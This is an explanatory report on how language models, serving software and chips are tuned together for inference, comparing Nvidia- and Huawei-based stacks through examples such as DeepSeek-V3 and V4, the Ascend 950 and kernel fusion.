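# Tuning AI models, software and chips together for inference, and what it means for competition between American and Chinese AI stacks

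## How a chip runs a language model

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, generates its answer to a prompt piece by piece, on chips that can cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Training happens once per model, but every request adds to the cost of inference. Ma and Patterson (2026), both at Google, argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that this cost determines whether AI services break even.

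The cost of running a model depends on the chip and on how well the model and the software that runs it suit that chip. Engineers call the full set of layers, from model to chip, the inference stack. Tuning means making a given model run fast on a given chip, and co-optimisation means changing two or more layers together so that the whole stack runs faster or cheaper. The debate over national competition is mostly about two stacks. One is based on the chips of Nvidia, the American market leader, and the other is being built by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, around its Ascend chips.

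### The layers of the stack

The top layer is the model, a very long list of numbers (the parameters, or weights) together with a recipe for combining them with an input. The developer's choices here fix in advance how much arithmetic and memory each answer will need. Below the model, the serving engine collects requests from many users, schedules them and shares out the chip's memory. The next layer, a framework and a compiler, translates the model's recipe into kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on the chip. The chip pairs arithmetic circuits with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies beside the processor. Large models do not fit on one chip, so links join several together.

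| Layer | Nvidia-based stack | Huawei-based stack |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; also open Chinese models | DeepSeek and other Chinese developers |
| Serving engine | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM | vLLM with an Ascend plug-in; MindIE LLM |
| Framework, compiler, kernels | PyTorch; CUDA | PyTorch with the TorchNPU adapter; Triton Ascend; CANN |
| Chip | Nvidia designs, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures | Huawei designs, SMIC of China manufactures |
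| Links | NVLink, joining 72 chips in the NVL72 rack | Unified Bus, joining 384 chips in the CloudMatrix 384 |

The American and Chinese stacks both use the open-source projects vLLM and PyTorch. Huawei wrote its own serving engine, but its *Introduction to MindIE LLM* now says the engine will get no new features or models and recommends the Ascend version of vLLM instead. That version relies on a plug-in interface that, according to vLLM (2025), the project's community and Huawei's Ascend team had worked on together since December 2024. According to ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, Huawei is deliberately extending its native software while also making its chips work with PyTorch, so that customers can replace Nvidia's chips with little difficulty.

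The Nvidia and Huawei stacks diverge most at the kernels. Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA and Huawei's Ascend chips with CANN, and neither platform runs on the other company's chips. Components within a single stack are also closely matched. vLLM's *Installation Guide* for Ascend lists a driver, a CANN release, a PyTorch version, an adapter and an engine version that its developers validated as a set, and warns users not to mix them with versions from other releases.

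Huawei's hardware is also not wholly Chinese so far. The research group Epoch AI cites a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, that found processor dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean makers Samsung and SK Hynix. CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is only now ramping up production of HBM.

### One request from prompt to answer

When a user pastes in a long document and asks for a summary, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The chip then works in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. The chip must run the whole model again for each new token because each token depends on the ones before it.

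Within each layer of the model, an operation called attention lets a token use information from earlier tokens. The chip stores the intermediate results that attention needs from those tokens, known as keys and values, in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Prefill fills the cache, and decode rereads it for every new token, adding an entry each time. Ma and Patterson note that only the cache connects the two stages, and operators often run them on different servers, sending the cache from one to the other.

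The cache grows with the length of the text, at a rate that depends on the model's design. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) puts the part of the cache that spans the whole context at 890 bytes per token, about 437 times less than in the company's first model. With a context of 100,000 tokens, that part takes up 89 megabytes for a single user, compared with roughly 39 gigabytes in the first model.

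### The roofline rule

A chip can do arithmetic and fetch data from memory at the same time, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace. Engineers call this the roofline rule:

*time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)*

In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) applies it to language models using two further facts. Each parameter a token uses requires two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The chip also has to fetch each parameter from memory once per step, however many users share that step.

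In an idealised example, a model has 40 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for each token, stored at one byte each. The chip reads its memory at 4 terabytes a second and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on one-byte numbers. (These are also Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but they serve here only as round numbers.) With a single user, each decode step moves 40 gigabytes, which takes 10 milliseconds. The step's 80 billion arithmetic operations would take only 0.08 milliseconds. The user therefore receives at most 100 tokens a second, and the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would make it twice as fast at this job, but doubling its arithmetic speed would make no difference.

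In prefill, the arithmetic takes longer than reading memory, the reverse of decode. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the chip still reads the 40 gigabytes once, in 10 milliseconds, but its 640 trillion operations take 0.64 seconds. Decoding a 1,000-token answer then takes ten seconds, so prefill handles eight times as many tokens in about a sixteenth of the time.

The chip in the example can do 250 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but single-user decode needs only two operations per byte. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise puts decode at one to two operations per byte, while prefill can approach the chip's peak. In *FlexLLM*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia A100 and found that use of its arithmetic circuits was high in prefill and dropped sharply in decode. *SPAD* (2025) simulated an Nvidia H100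 with half its cores removed, and decode slowed by only 22%. That is more than the idealised rule predicts, but far less than the doubling of decode time expected if arithmetic were the limit.

The most direct way to move fewer bytes is to store each number in fewer bits. The FP8 format uses 8 bits, or one byte, per number, and FP4 uses half that. Storing the example model in FP4 would cut the 10 milliseconds to five, and chips with suitable circuits also do FP4 arithmetic faster. But FP4 is less precise, because four bits can distinguish only 16 values. NVIDIA's version of the format, NVFP4, reduces this loss of precision by giving every block of 16 numbers its own scale factor.

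### Why services batch their users

Serving one person at a time would leave most of an expensive chip unused. A serving engine therefore decodes for many users in the same step, as a batch, and the weights that the chip has fetched do duty for all of them. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this to a single trip to a warehouse that fills many orders. For the example chip and model, leaving the KV cache aside for the moment, the rule gives these results:

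| Users in the batch | Time to read weights | Time for arithmetic | Speed per user | Total output of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 0.08 ms | 100 tokens/s | 100 tokens/s |
| 25 | 10 ms | 2 ms | 100 tokens/s | 2,500 tokens/s |
| 125 | 10 ms | 10 ms | 100 tokens/s | 12,500 tokens/s |
| 250 | 10 ms | 20 ms | 50 tokens/s | 12,500 tokens/s |

Up to 125 users, adding another doesn't lengthen the 10-millisecond step. At 125, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters from memory. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit, and more users slow everybody down without adding to the chip's output. Erdil's general formula for this threshold is bytes per parameter times arithmetic speed, divided by twice the bandwidth. A chip with high arithmetic speed relative to its bandwidth therefore needs more users to keep it busy.

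Requests wait only briefly for a batch. In a blackboard lecture, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, compares batches to scheduled trains. A new step starts about every 20 milliseconds, whether or not the batch is full, and a request that just misses one waits for the next. The worst case is therefore about 40 milliseconds, 20 for the wait and 20 for the step itself.

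Unlike the weights, the KV cache cannot be shared among users, because each has a different conversation. The time spent rereading caches therefore grows with every user added to the batch. If all 125 users in the example had a context of 100,000 tokens and caches as compact as that of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, their caches would add up to about 11 gigabytes, and rereading them in full would lengthen each step by less than 3 milliseconds. If the cache instead took as much memory per token as in DeepSeek's first model, a single user's cache would be about as large as the weights. The Ascend 950DT, with 144 gigabytes of memory, would have room for two such users. Long conversations can therefore move a service from the arithmetic limit back to the memory limit, in capacity as well as in bandwidth.

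### Mixture of experts, and models too big for one chip

Unlike the model in the example so far, most leading models now use only some of their parameters for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, many layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4, for instance, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Using fewer parameters per token reduces the arithmetic, but the memory must still hold all of them.

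This makes large batches even more important. Different tokens go to different experts, so a busy chip reads nearly all the experts at each step, but each expert processes only some of the batch. NVIDIA calculates the number of tokens per expert as the number of tokens in the batch times the experts active per token, divided by the total number of experts. DeepSeek-R1 uses eight of 256 experts for each token, so an expert processes one token in 32 on average. The service would need a batch of 4,000 tokens to give each expert the 125 that keep the example chip's arithmetic units busy.

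Pope's rougher rule for current GPUs is that the batch should exceed 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. He gets two to three thousand for DeepSeek's design, but he assumes that 32 of the 256 experts are active. The rule gives nearly 6,000 with the parameter counts he quotes for DeepSeek-V3, 37 billion active out of about 700 billion. Either batch size is feasible for a large service but difficult for a small one.

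At half a byte per parameter, 1.6 trillion parameters occupy 800 gigabytes, several times what any one chip's memory holds. The usual solution is expert parallelism, in which each chip stores a few of the experts. At each layer that contains experts, tokens travel to the chips that hold their experts and the results travel back, so any chip may need to send data to any other. Spreading the experts across many chips also increases the total memory bandwidth, because the chips read their shares of the weights simultaneously.

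The links between chips then also limit speed. The chips joined by the fastest links form the scale-up domain, which held eight chips in Nvidia's previous generation and holds 72 in the NVL72. Pope says the connections leading out of a rack run at about an eighth of the speed of those inside, so a layer spread over two racks spends much of its time waiting for data to move between them. In his account, this effectively limits an expert layer to what fits in one rack. Ma and Patterson point out that decode sends many small messages, for which the delay before a message arrives matters more than the link's bandwidth.

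Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips across 16 racks in one domain. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* describes the network as flat, with 6,912 optical modules and no slower tier between racks. Epoch AI sees this as Huawei's broader strategy of using more chips to compensate for each chip's shortcomings, and calls it the area where Huawei is arguably most competitive with Nvidia.

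### Peak speed, delivered speed and how to measure them

The roofline rule gives a minimum time, and real systems can take much longer. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measures this gap by dividing the time a decode step would take at the chip's data-sheet bandwidth by the median time of 30 measured steps, so a perfect system would score one.

For a single user of a large model the score can be very low. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks inference, gives the example in its *InferenceX Articles* of GLM-5, a Chinese model, running on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. In FP4 the server must read about 21 gigabytes for each token, and its combined bandwidth is 64 terabytes a second, so it can generate at most 3,047 tokens a second. The fastest result with conventional software on any Nvidia system in the firm's data was 256, even with short prompts. SemiAnalysis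 attributes the gap to delay. Conventional engines launch thousands of separate kernels in sequence, each needing a little setup and synchronisation, and memory takes as long to start returning data as it did generations ago, even if it then delivers more. These delays are hard to see at ordinary speeds, but they take up most of the time when a token should take a third of a millisecond.

Data sheets can also understate the difference between two systems. SemiAnalysis found that, at 75 tokens a second per user, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 delivered up to 55 times the performance of the older H100, although bandwidth per chip had little more than doubled. The larger scale-up domain probably accounts for much of this gain, since it lets an operator spread experts over 72 chips, compared with eight in the older server.

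Analysts who compare countries often count in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's rated computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI, which uses the unit, warns that it leaves out memory, links and software, and expects Huawei's chips to perform below their rated figure because CANN is much less mature than CUDA. Software also changes faster than hardware. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) observe in *InferenceMAX™* that new chips bring a jump in performance about once a year, whereas the software on existing chips improves day by day.

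Comparing delivered speed requires three measures. *Throughput per chip* is the number of tokens a system produces each second for all users, divided by the number of chips. *Speed per user* is the number of tokens one person receives each second during decode. It excludes the wait for the first token, which depends mainly on prefill. *Cost per token* depends on throughput. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, calculates it from a chip's hourly price and the system's output.

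Generating tokens faster for each user reduces a chip's total throughput, which raises the cost per token. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second per chip. At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens would cost around 9 cents at the slower speed and $2.78 at the faster one. Some customers pay more for speed, and Dwarkesh Podcast mentions coding services with a fast mode that charges six times the price for two and a half times the speed. A claim that one chip is twice as fast as another therefore means little unless it specifies the model, the software and the speed per user used in the comparison.

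A chip's peak speed is fixed when it is made, but the speed it delivers also depends on later work by the people who write models, kernels and serving engines, and they put more of that work into some chips than others. Does tuning a model for Nvidia's chips make Nvidia's whole ecosystem faster and harder to leave, and could tuning models for Huawei's Ascend chips do the same for Huawei? How much would either effect matter compared with the number and quality of chips that the United States and China can each produce?

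## How models and chips are designed to fit each other

Developers fix a model's dimensions before they train it, and changing them later can mean retraining it. Chip designers commit to circuits, memory and links years before they know which models their chip will run, so each side has to plan around what the other is likely to build. A poor match wastes memory, arithmetic or link capacity that software cannot easily recover later.

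### What a model designer can choose

Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which chips carry out in blocks of fixed size. If a matrix doesn't divide evenly into blocks, part of the last block is wasted. With blocks 128 wide, a matrix 130 wide takes up two blocks and leaves almost half the space in them unused, while a matrix 3,072 wide fills exactly 24. The main dimensions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, are all multiples of 128. NVIDIA also considers the balance between a model's width and its number of layers a key design choice. Layers run one after another, so a wide model with few layers gives the chip larger matrices and fewer steps to run in sequence.

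The design of attention determines the size of the KV cache. Attention runs many small calculations in parallel, called heads, and in the original design each head stores its own keys and values for every token. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. This shrinks the cache and lets several heads use each byte the chip fetches, which is why NVIDIA's checklist for model developers includes the number of heads per set. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short vector per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B, which both use grouped-query attention.

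In a mixture of experts, the designer also decides how many experts there are, how many each token uses and how wide each one is. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, examines how these choices affect inference for Qwen3-235B, which sends each token to eight of its 128 experts. The experts are spread over 64 chips of an NVL72 rack, two to a chip, and each chip can do 1,250 FP4 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. The paper calculates that every expert would need at least 1,418 tokens per step to keep the arithmetic circuits busy, while services that promise quick replies typically supply a few hundred. The calculation counts a full byte for each number, but an FP4 number takes up half a byte. Using half a byte lowers the threshold to about 430 tokens, so fewer services fall short of it than the paper implies.

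With larger batches, the links between chips become the bottleneck. Elango and colleagues calculate that sending tokens to their experts and back takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic. They count only one of the three matrices in each expert, but even with all three, communication would take about three times as long as the arithmetic.

Link traffic grows with the number of experts each token uses and with the length of the vector that represents a token. The amount of weight data to read grows with the vector's length and the experts' width. Using fewer or narrower experts tends to make the model worse, so Elango and colleagues shorten the vector, compressing it before it goes to the experts and expanding the result afterwards. Compressing it fourfold, for example, would let a model have four times as many experts and use four times as many per token with the same traffic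 and memory. In training runs with up to 95 billion parameters, this design was more accurate than a standard one at equal inference cost, and Nvidia adopted it for its Nemotron-3 Super and Ultra models. Compressing the vector too much loses information the task requires.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the Nvidia H800

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, shows how one chip's weakness can shape a model. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with American export rules. Nvidia had cut the bandwidth of the links inside each eight-chip server from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, or 200 in each direction. The connections between servers were slower still, at 50 gigabytes a second per chip. Zhao and colleagues estimate that in practice about 160 gigabytes a second was usable within a server and 40 between servers, a ratio of four to one.

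V3 has 256 experts, and each token uses eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. With 32 experts on each of eight servers, a token's eight experts could be on eight different servers, and the token would cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek therefore restricted the router to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once for each server, and the faster links inside the server pass it to any other chips that hold its experts. The limit halves the worst-case traffic on the slow network, but the router cannot always pick the eight experts that suit a token best.

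During training, the workaround also occupied up to 20 of the H800's processor cores, which had to move data between the two networks instead of doing arithmetic. For inference, DeepSeek had the network cards move the data directly, which left the cores free.

Other features of V3 suit almost any chip. One is a small extra module that predicts the token after the next one. The main model checks this prediction in the following step, which takes little extra time because decode leaves arithmetic circuits idle. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of the predictions are right and that the method makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

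V3 was also the first large open model trained in FP8. DeepSeek had found that, on smaller models, FP8 reduced accuracy by less than 0.25% compared with a 16-bit format.

### UE8M0, a number format for "domestic chips"

DeepSeek's FP8 models, like NVFP4, use a scale factor for each block of numbers. In V3, one factor covers 128 intermediate results or a 128 by 128 block of weights. When DeepSeek released V3.1 on 21 August 2025, it announced that the model used a format called UE8M0 for these factors. The company added in a comment that the format was "designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips", as translated in Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*.

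The name stands for an unsigned number with eight bits of exponent and no mantissa, the part that holds a number's digits. Colfax Research explains that the scale factor can therefore only be a power of two, from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷. Multiplying by a power of two only changes the exponent, which takes very simple circuits. This restriction reduces accuracy somewhat, because a block whose ideal factor is 6 must use 4 or 8.

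Investors took the comment as news about Chinese chips. Shares in the manufacturer SMIC rose 14%, and those of the chip designer Cambricon rose by the daily limit. Fortune (2025) saw the change as a sign of resilience against American export controls. But the South China Morning Post pointed out that DeepSeek had not named a chip vendor or said whether it meant training or inference. Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025) concluded that investors appeared to have misunderstood the comment.

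Colfax Research traces UE8M0 to an open standard of the Open Compute Project, a hardware industry group, so it is not a Chinese format. vLLM's documentation lists UE8M0 scaling factors for FP8 and FP4 inputs on Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and GB200. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, DeepSeek's own kernels use 32-bit factors. The format so favours newer chips over older ones, whether Chinese or American.

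UE8M0 also saves little memory traffic. It cuts the scale factor for each block of 128 one-byte numbers from 32 bits to eight, so the block and its factor together shrink from 132 bytes to 129, or by about 2%. Geopolitechs puts the bandwidth saving at 75%, which matches the reduction in the scale factor alone.

### What DeepSeek-V4 saves, and compared with what

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. Its biggest change was to replace latent attention with two new types that alternate from layer to layer. Both merge the cache entries of neighbouring tokens into a single entry, using weights learned in training.

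*Compressed sparse attention* keeps one entry for every four tokens. A small scoring component, the indexer, then selects the entries most relevant to the current token, and attention uses only those. With a context of a million tokens, a V4-Pro layer that uses this method stores 250,000 entries and selects 1,024.

*Heavily compressed attention* keeps one entry for every 128 tokens. At a million tokens, that is only about 7,800 entries, few enough to use them all, so it skips the selection.

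Both types also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent text tends to matter most.

DeepSeek's estimates of the savings refer to two different baselines, both at a context of one million tokens:

| Measure | V4-Pro | V4-Flash, the smaller version | Baseline (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 27% | 10% | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| KV cache | 10% | 7% | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| KV cache | about 2% | about 2% | Grouped-query attention with eight sets of keys and values, stored in 16 bits |

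V3.2 was already an efficient model that selected which tokens to attend to. The 2% figure looks more dramatic because its baseline is a more conventional design, and it is the source of the "50x" reduction that Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report for SemiAnalysis in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. For a single user with a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache would take up about five gigabytes. The conventional model with the same 61 layers would need about 250 gigabytes, more than the memory of most chips.

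Most of the reduction in arithmetic disappears with short prompts. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and V3.2 uses 37 billion, so V4-Pro needs roughly a third more operations when the context is short. V4-Flash uses 13 billion and needs fewer operations than V3.2 at any length.

DeepSeek also stores the experts' weights in FP4. It simulated FP4 rounding in the last phase of training so that the model could adapt and lose less accuracy. The FP4 weights save memory and reading time but don't yet speed up the arithmetic. V4 multiplies them by FP8 values, and according to *DeepSeek-V4*, existing chips do this no faster than they multiply two FP8 numbers. Future chips could in theory do it a third more efficiently.

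V4-Pro has 384 experts and uses six per token, where V3 had 256 and used eight. Each token is sent to a quarter fewer experts, but each expert receives only one token in 64, compared with one in 32 for V3. The 4,000-token batch that gave each of V3's experts 125 tokens would have to grow to 8,000 to give V4-Pro's experts the same number. V4's design thus favours large services, and systems that can spread experts over many closely linked chips.

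### Did DeepSeek build V4 for Huawei?

FUNDA (2026), an investor newsletter, called DeepSeek's V4 the first model custom-built for non-Nvidia chips, especially Huawei's Ascend. Shan and colleagues write more cautiously that DeepSeek designed it "in part" for inference on Ascend.

V3's limit of four servers per token suggests how to test the claim. The limit made the router less free and paid off only where links between servers were slow. If DeepSeek had built V4 specifically for Ascend, one would expect to find a similar choice, one that is costly elsewhere and pays off on Huawei's chips. The main choices in V4 look different:

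| Choice in V4 | What it does | Which chips benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed KV cache | Saves memory, bandwidth and, at long contexts, arithmetic | Any, and most of all those short of memory |
| Expert weights in FP4 | Saves memory and bandwidth | Any |
| Six experts per token | Reduces traffic between chips | Any that share a model |
| No limit on servers per token | Lets the router choose freely | Those in large scale-up domains, such as the NVL72 and CloudMatrix 384 |
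| One scale factor per 32 FP4 weights, in an open standard format | Limits the loss of accuracy | Those with circuits for the format, including Blackwell |

None of these choices favours Ascend alone. Shan and colleagues say the new attention design was meant mainly to shrink the KV cache, and a smaller cache helps every vendor. NVIDIA promotes the same savings to developers who run V4 on Blackwell.

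The specifications of Huawei's decode chip, the Ascend 950DT, don't suggest that V4 was specially tailored to it either. By Epoch AI's figures, the chip has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300 but only about a seventh of its FP4 arithmetic speed. Someone designing a model only for the 950DT would therefore try to reduce arithmetic first. V4 cuts the cache more than the arithmetic, and as memory traffic falls, the 950DT reaches its arithmetic limit sooner than the B300 does.

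FUNDA argues that Ascend depends on large, regular matrix operations and handles many small operations and complicated attention poorly. This counts against FUNDA's own conclusion, because V4 has two kinds of attention, plus an indexer and a separate window for recent tokens. DeepSeek reports that the architecture would have produced hundreds of small operations if its engineers had not merged most of them into larger kernels.

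The evidence that Huawei and DeepSeek worked together on software is stronger. Huawei announced that its whole line of Ascend SuperNode systems was "fully adapted" to V4 for inference and credited close collaboration before the release, according to the South China Morning Post. DeepSeek also tested its method of overlapping communication with arithmetic in the expert layers on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, though the fused kernel it published for this, MegaMoE, is written for CUDA. But Huawei could have adapted its software to V4 without DeepSeek having designed the model around Ascend chips. DeepSeek most likely designed V4 for scarce memory in general, with Ascend as one of the chips it had in mind.

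### Chips designed with models in mind

Chip designers also adapt to models. Zhao and colleagues list several problems DeepSeek had with Hopper. Hopper's matrix units kept too few digits when adding up FP8 products, and they could not apply the scale factors themselves, so partial results had to move to other circuits and back. Blackwell removes the second problem. Nvidia's *Blackwell SM100 GEMMs* describes instructions that apply a scale factor to each block of 16 or 32 numbers during the matrix multiplication, and that process FP4 at four times Hopper's FP8 rate. Nvidia had announced Blackwell before V3 came out, so it had seen the same need as DeepSeek and was not responding to DeepSeek's request.

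DeepSeek also asked for dedicated circuits to handle communication, so that processor cores would no longer have to. Huawei's Ascend 950 has such circuits. Shan and colleagues explain that these circuits can move data between chips and add up the results without using the cores that do the model's arithmetic, and that Google's and Amazon's AI chips have similar ones.

Nvidia's 72-chip scale-up domain addresses the problem that V3's routing limit had worked around. Zhao and colleagues estimate the benefit of faster links, assuming that every chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Over links of 50 gigabytes a second, sending the tokens to nine experts and back takes 121 microseconds per layer. DeepSeek alternates between two batches so that chips can compute on one while the other's data is in transit. This doubles the time per layer, which adds up to 14.8 milliseconds per token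 over 61 layers. A user would therefore receive at most 67 tokens a second. With the NVL72's links, which carry 900 gigabytes a second, the limit would be about 1,200.

Zhao and colleagues stress that the higher figure is theoretical. It also assumes one expert per chip, but V3's 256 experts would have to share 72 chips. Still, the estimate explains why a larger domain suits models with many experts. Models and chips now influence each other. Elango and colleagues chose 64 chips for their example to keep all expert traffic inside one NVL72.

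DeepSeek now prefers more headroom in a chip's power supply to ever faster links. In *DeepSeek-V4*, it advises chip makers that extra bandwidth brings diminishing returns once links are fast enough for communication to overlap fully with computation. It wants the power headroom because fused kernels put a heavy load on arithmetic, memory and network at the same time.

Huawei adapted the Ascend 950 to the two stages of inference by making two versions of it. Both use the same compute die, so they have the same arithmetic speed, but they differ in memory:

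| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Prefill and recommendation | Decode and training |
| Memory capacity | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |

In the earlier example, with 40 gigabytes of active weights, each decode step for one user would take 10 milliseconds on the 950DT and 25 on the 950PR, so the 950DT would produce 100 tokens a second and the 950PR 40. Prefill of an 8,000-token prompt would take 0.64 seconds on either chip, because arithmetic limits the speed and even the slower memory delivers the weights in 25 milliseconds.

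Epoch AI links the split to Huawei's limited access to HBM. When mass production of the 950PR began in early 2026, CXMT could not yet supply enough HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips, but it already made plenty of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR from the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the processor to be HBM. The split let Huawei save its HBM for the 950DT, where bandwidth matters most. Huawei also shrank the two processor dies from about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C to about 400, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

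### Can a model's shape tie it to one kind of chip?

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks a model can be fitted so closely to one chip that other chips are at a disadvantage when running it. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he argues that DeepSeek shaped V3's experts for Hopper and V4's for Blackwell and Huawei's chip. He says Google's AI chips, called TPUs, run Google's models very well but "suck at running DeepSeek". He says the same happens between generations of one company's chips, with a Gemini model optimised for a new TPU running much worse on an old one.

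Patel's first reason is the size of the matrix unit. An Nvidia GPU has many small processors, which draw on their own registers, shared memory and caches, according to *SPMW* (2026). A TPU relies on systolic arrays, which are large grids of multiplying circuits that pass numbers to their neighbours. The grid in an early TPU measured 256 by 256, according to *Tools and Methodologies for System-Level Design* (2025). Filling a grid with numbers and emptying it takes time, and a larger grid needs more work to make up for that time.

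*ThAME* (2026) calculates that a 64-by-64 grid loses 190 cycles per block of weights to filling and emptying if it holds the weights in place while tokens flow through it. An expert that receives 32 tokens, the number Zhao and colleagues assumed for V3, provides only 32 cycles of useful work. For a 256-by-256 grid, the same formula gives a loss of 766 cycles. A model with many experts and few tokens for each could therefore run inefficiently on a TPU. But engineers can also arrange the calculation so that the grid accumulates results in place and the long side of the matrix flows through it, in which case *ThAME* puts the loss on the smaller grid at 3%. And when memory reads limit speed, some idle arithmetic cycles don't slow inference.

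His second reason is the network. Nvidia connects up to 72 chips through switches, so any chip can reach any other directly. Google connects about 8,000 chips without switches, so data often has to pass through other chips on the way, which makes expert parallelism harder.

Both mechanisms are plausible, but Patel gives no measurements for DeepSeek on TPUs. Poor results could also be simply because engineers have spent far less time tuning DeepSeek's models for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips. Only a comparison with well-tuned software on both could separate the two explanations, and Patel says SemiAnalysis is adding TPUs to its benchmark. He also believes the same expert shapes in V4 suit both Blackwell and Ascend, which suggests that a model can fit more than one kind of chip well.

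## How kernels, compilers and serving software are tuned

Once the model and the chip are fixed, engineers can still change which operations share a kernel, which run at the same time and which machine does what. These changes can often make inference much faster. In the earlier GLM-5 example, conventional software reached 256 tokens a second on hardware with enough memory bandwidth for 3,047.

### Fusing kernels

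An ordinary kernel reads its input from HBM, works on it in the small, fast memory inside the chip and writes the result back to HBM. The next kernel then has to read that result from HBM. A fused kernel performs several operations in one pass and keeps the intermediate results inside the chip.

The step that merges DeepSeek-V4's cache entries is a good candidate for kernel fusion. According to LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0*, which describes the serving engine SGLang, a simple version of this step makes five round trips to HBM and can take longer than the attention computation that follows. SGLang's fused version makes two. On an Nvidia H200, it uses up to 80% of peak memory bandwidth and runs more than ten times as fast as a plain PyTorch version. The reduction in trips would account for a speedup of only about 2.5 times. The rest probably comes from launching fewer kernels and reading memory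 in a better order.

Each launch also takes time on the server's ordinary processor, which has to check a kernel's inputs before starting it. DeepSeek found that these checks took tens or hundreds of microseconds per launch when they ran in Python. At 50 microseconds per launch, the checks for 200 launches would take 10 milliseconds, as long as the whole decode step in the earlier example. *DeepSeek-V4* describes generating a small launcher program with each kernel, which cuts the checks to less than a microsecond per launch. Serving engines can also record a step's whole sequence of kernels once and replay it, a feature Nvidia calls CUDA graphs.

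Sometimes engineers replace the algorithm as well. With a context of a million tokens, V4's indexer picks the highest-scoring entries out of about 250,000. Sorting them all can take more than 100 microseconds, which would add over 3 milliseconds to a step in V4-Pro, where about 30 layers do this. SGLang's kernel instead counts how many scores fall into each range, works out the cut-off and keeps only the entries above it, which LMSYS says takes about 15 microseconds.

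A kernel written for one model's dimensions can fail on another's. Nvidia's engine TensorRT-LLM had a fused kernel for vectors of 4,096 numbers, the length V4-Flash uses, but V4-Pro uses vectors of 7,168. Shan and colleagues report that Nvidia's engineers removed the check that rejected other lengths without adapting the kernel. The engine then ran V4-Pro without crashing but produced invalid text. SemiAnalysis traced the fault and submitted a fix more than a week later.

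### MegaMoE and its waves of experts

MegaMoE, DeepSeek's kernel for expert layers, fuses computation with communication between chips. An expert layer has four main stages. *Dispatch* sends each token's vector to the chips that hold its experts. Two rounds of matrix multiplication follow, and *combine* sends the results back. Dispatch and combine use the links between chips, while the multiplications use each chip's arithmetic circuits and memory. If the stages run in sequence, the links are idle during the multiplications and the arithmetic circuits during the transfers.

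DeepSeek calculates that perfect overlap would make an expert layer in V4-Flash 1.92 times as fast. That implies about 92 microseconds of communication for every 100 of computation. Combine sends two bytes per number and dispatch only one, so combine takes up about 61 of the 92 microseconds. The first round of multiplication uses two of an expert's three matrices, and therefore about 67 of the 100. Three schedules then give these times:

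| Schedule | Time for the layer |
|---|---|
| All four stages in sequence | 192 microseconds |
| Dispatch overlaps the first multiplication, combine overlaps the second | 128 microseconds |
| All stages overlap | About 100 microseconds |

Comet, an earlier system, uses the paired schedule. It loses time because the combine step takes longer than the multiplication it runs alongside, and combine cannot use the time earlier in the layer when the links are idle.

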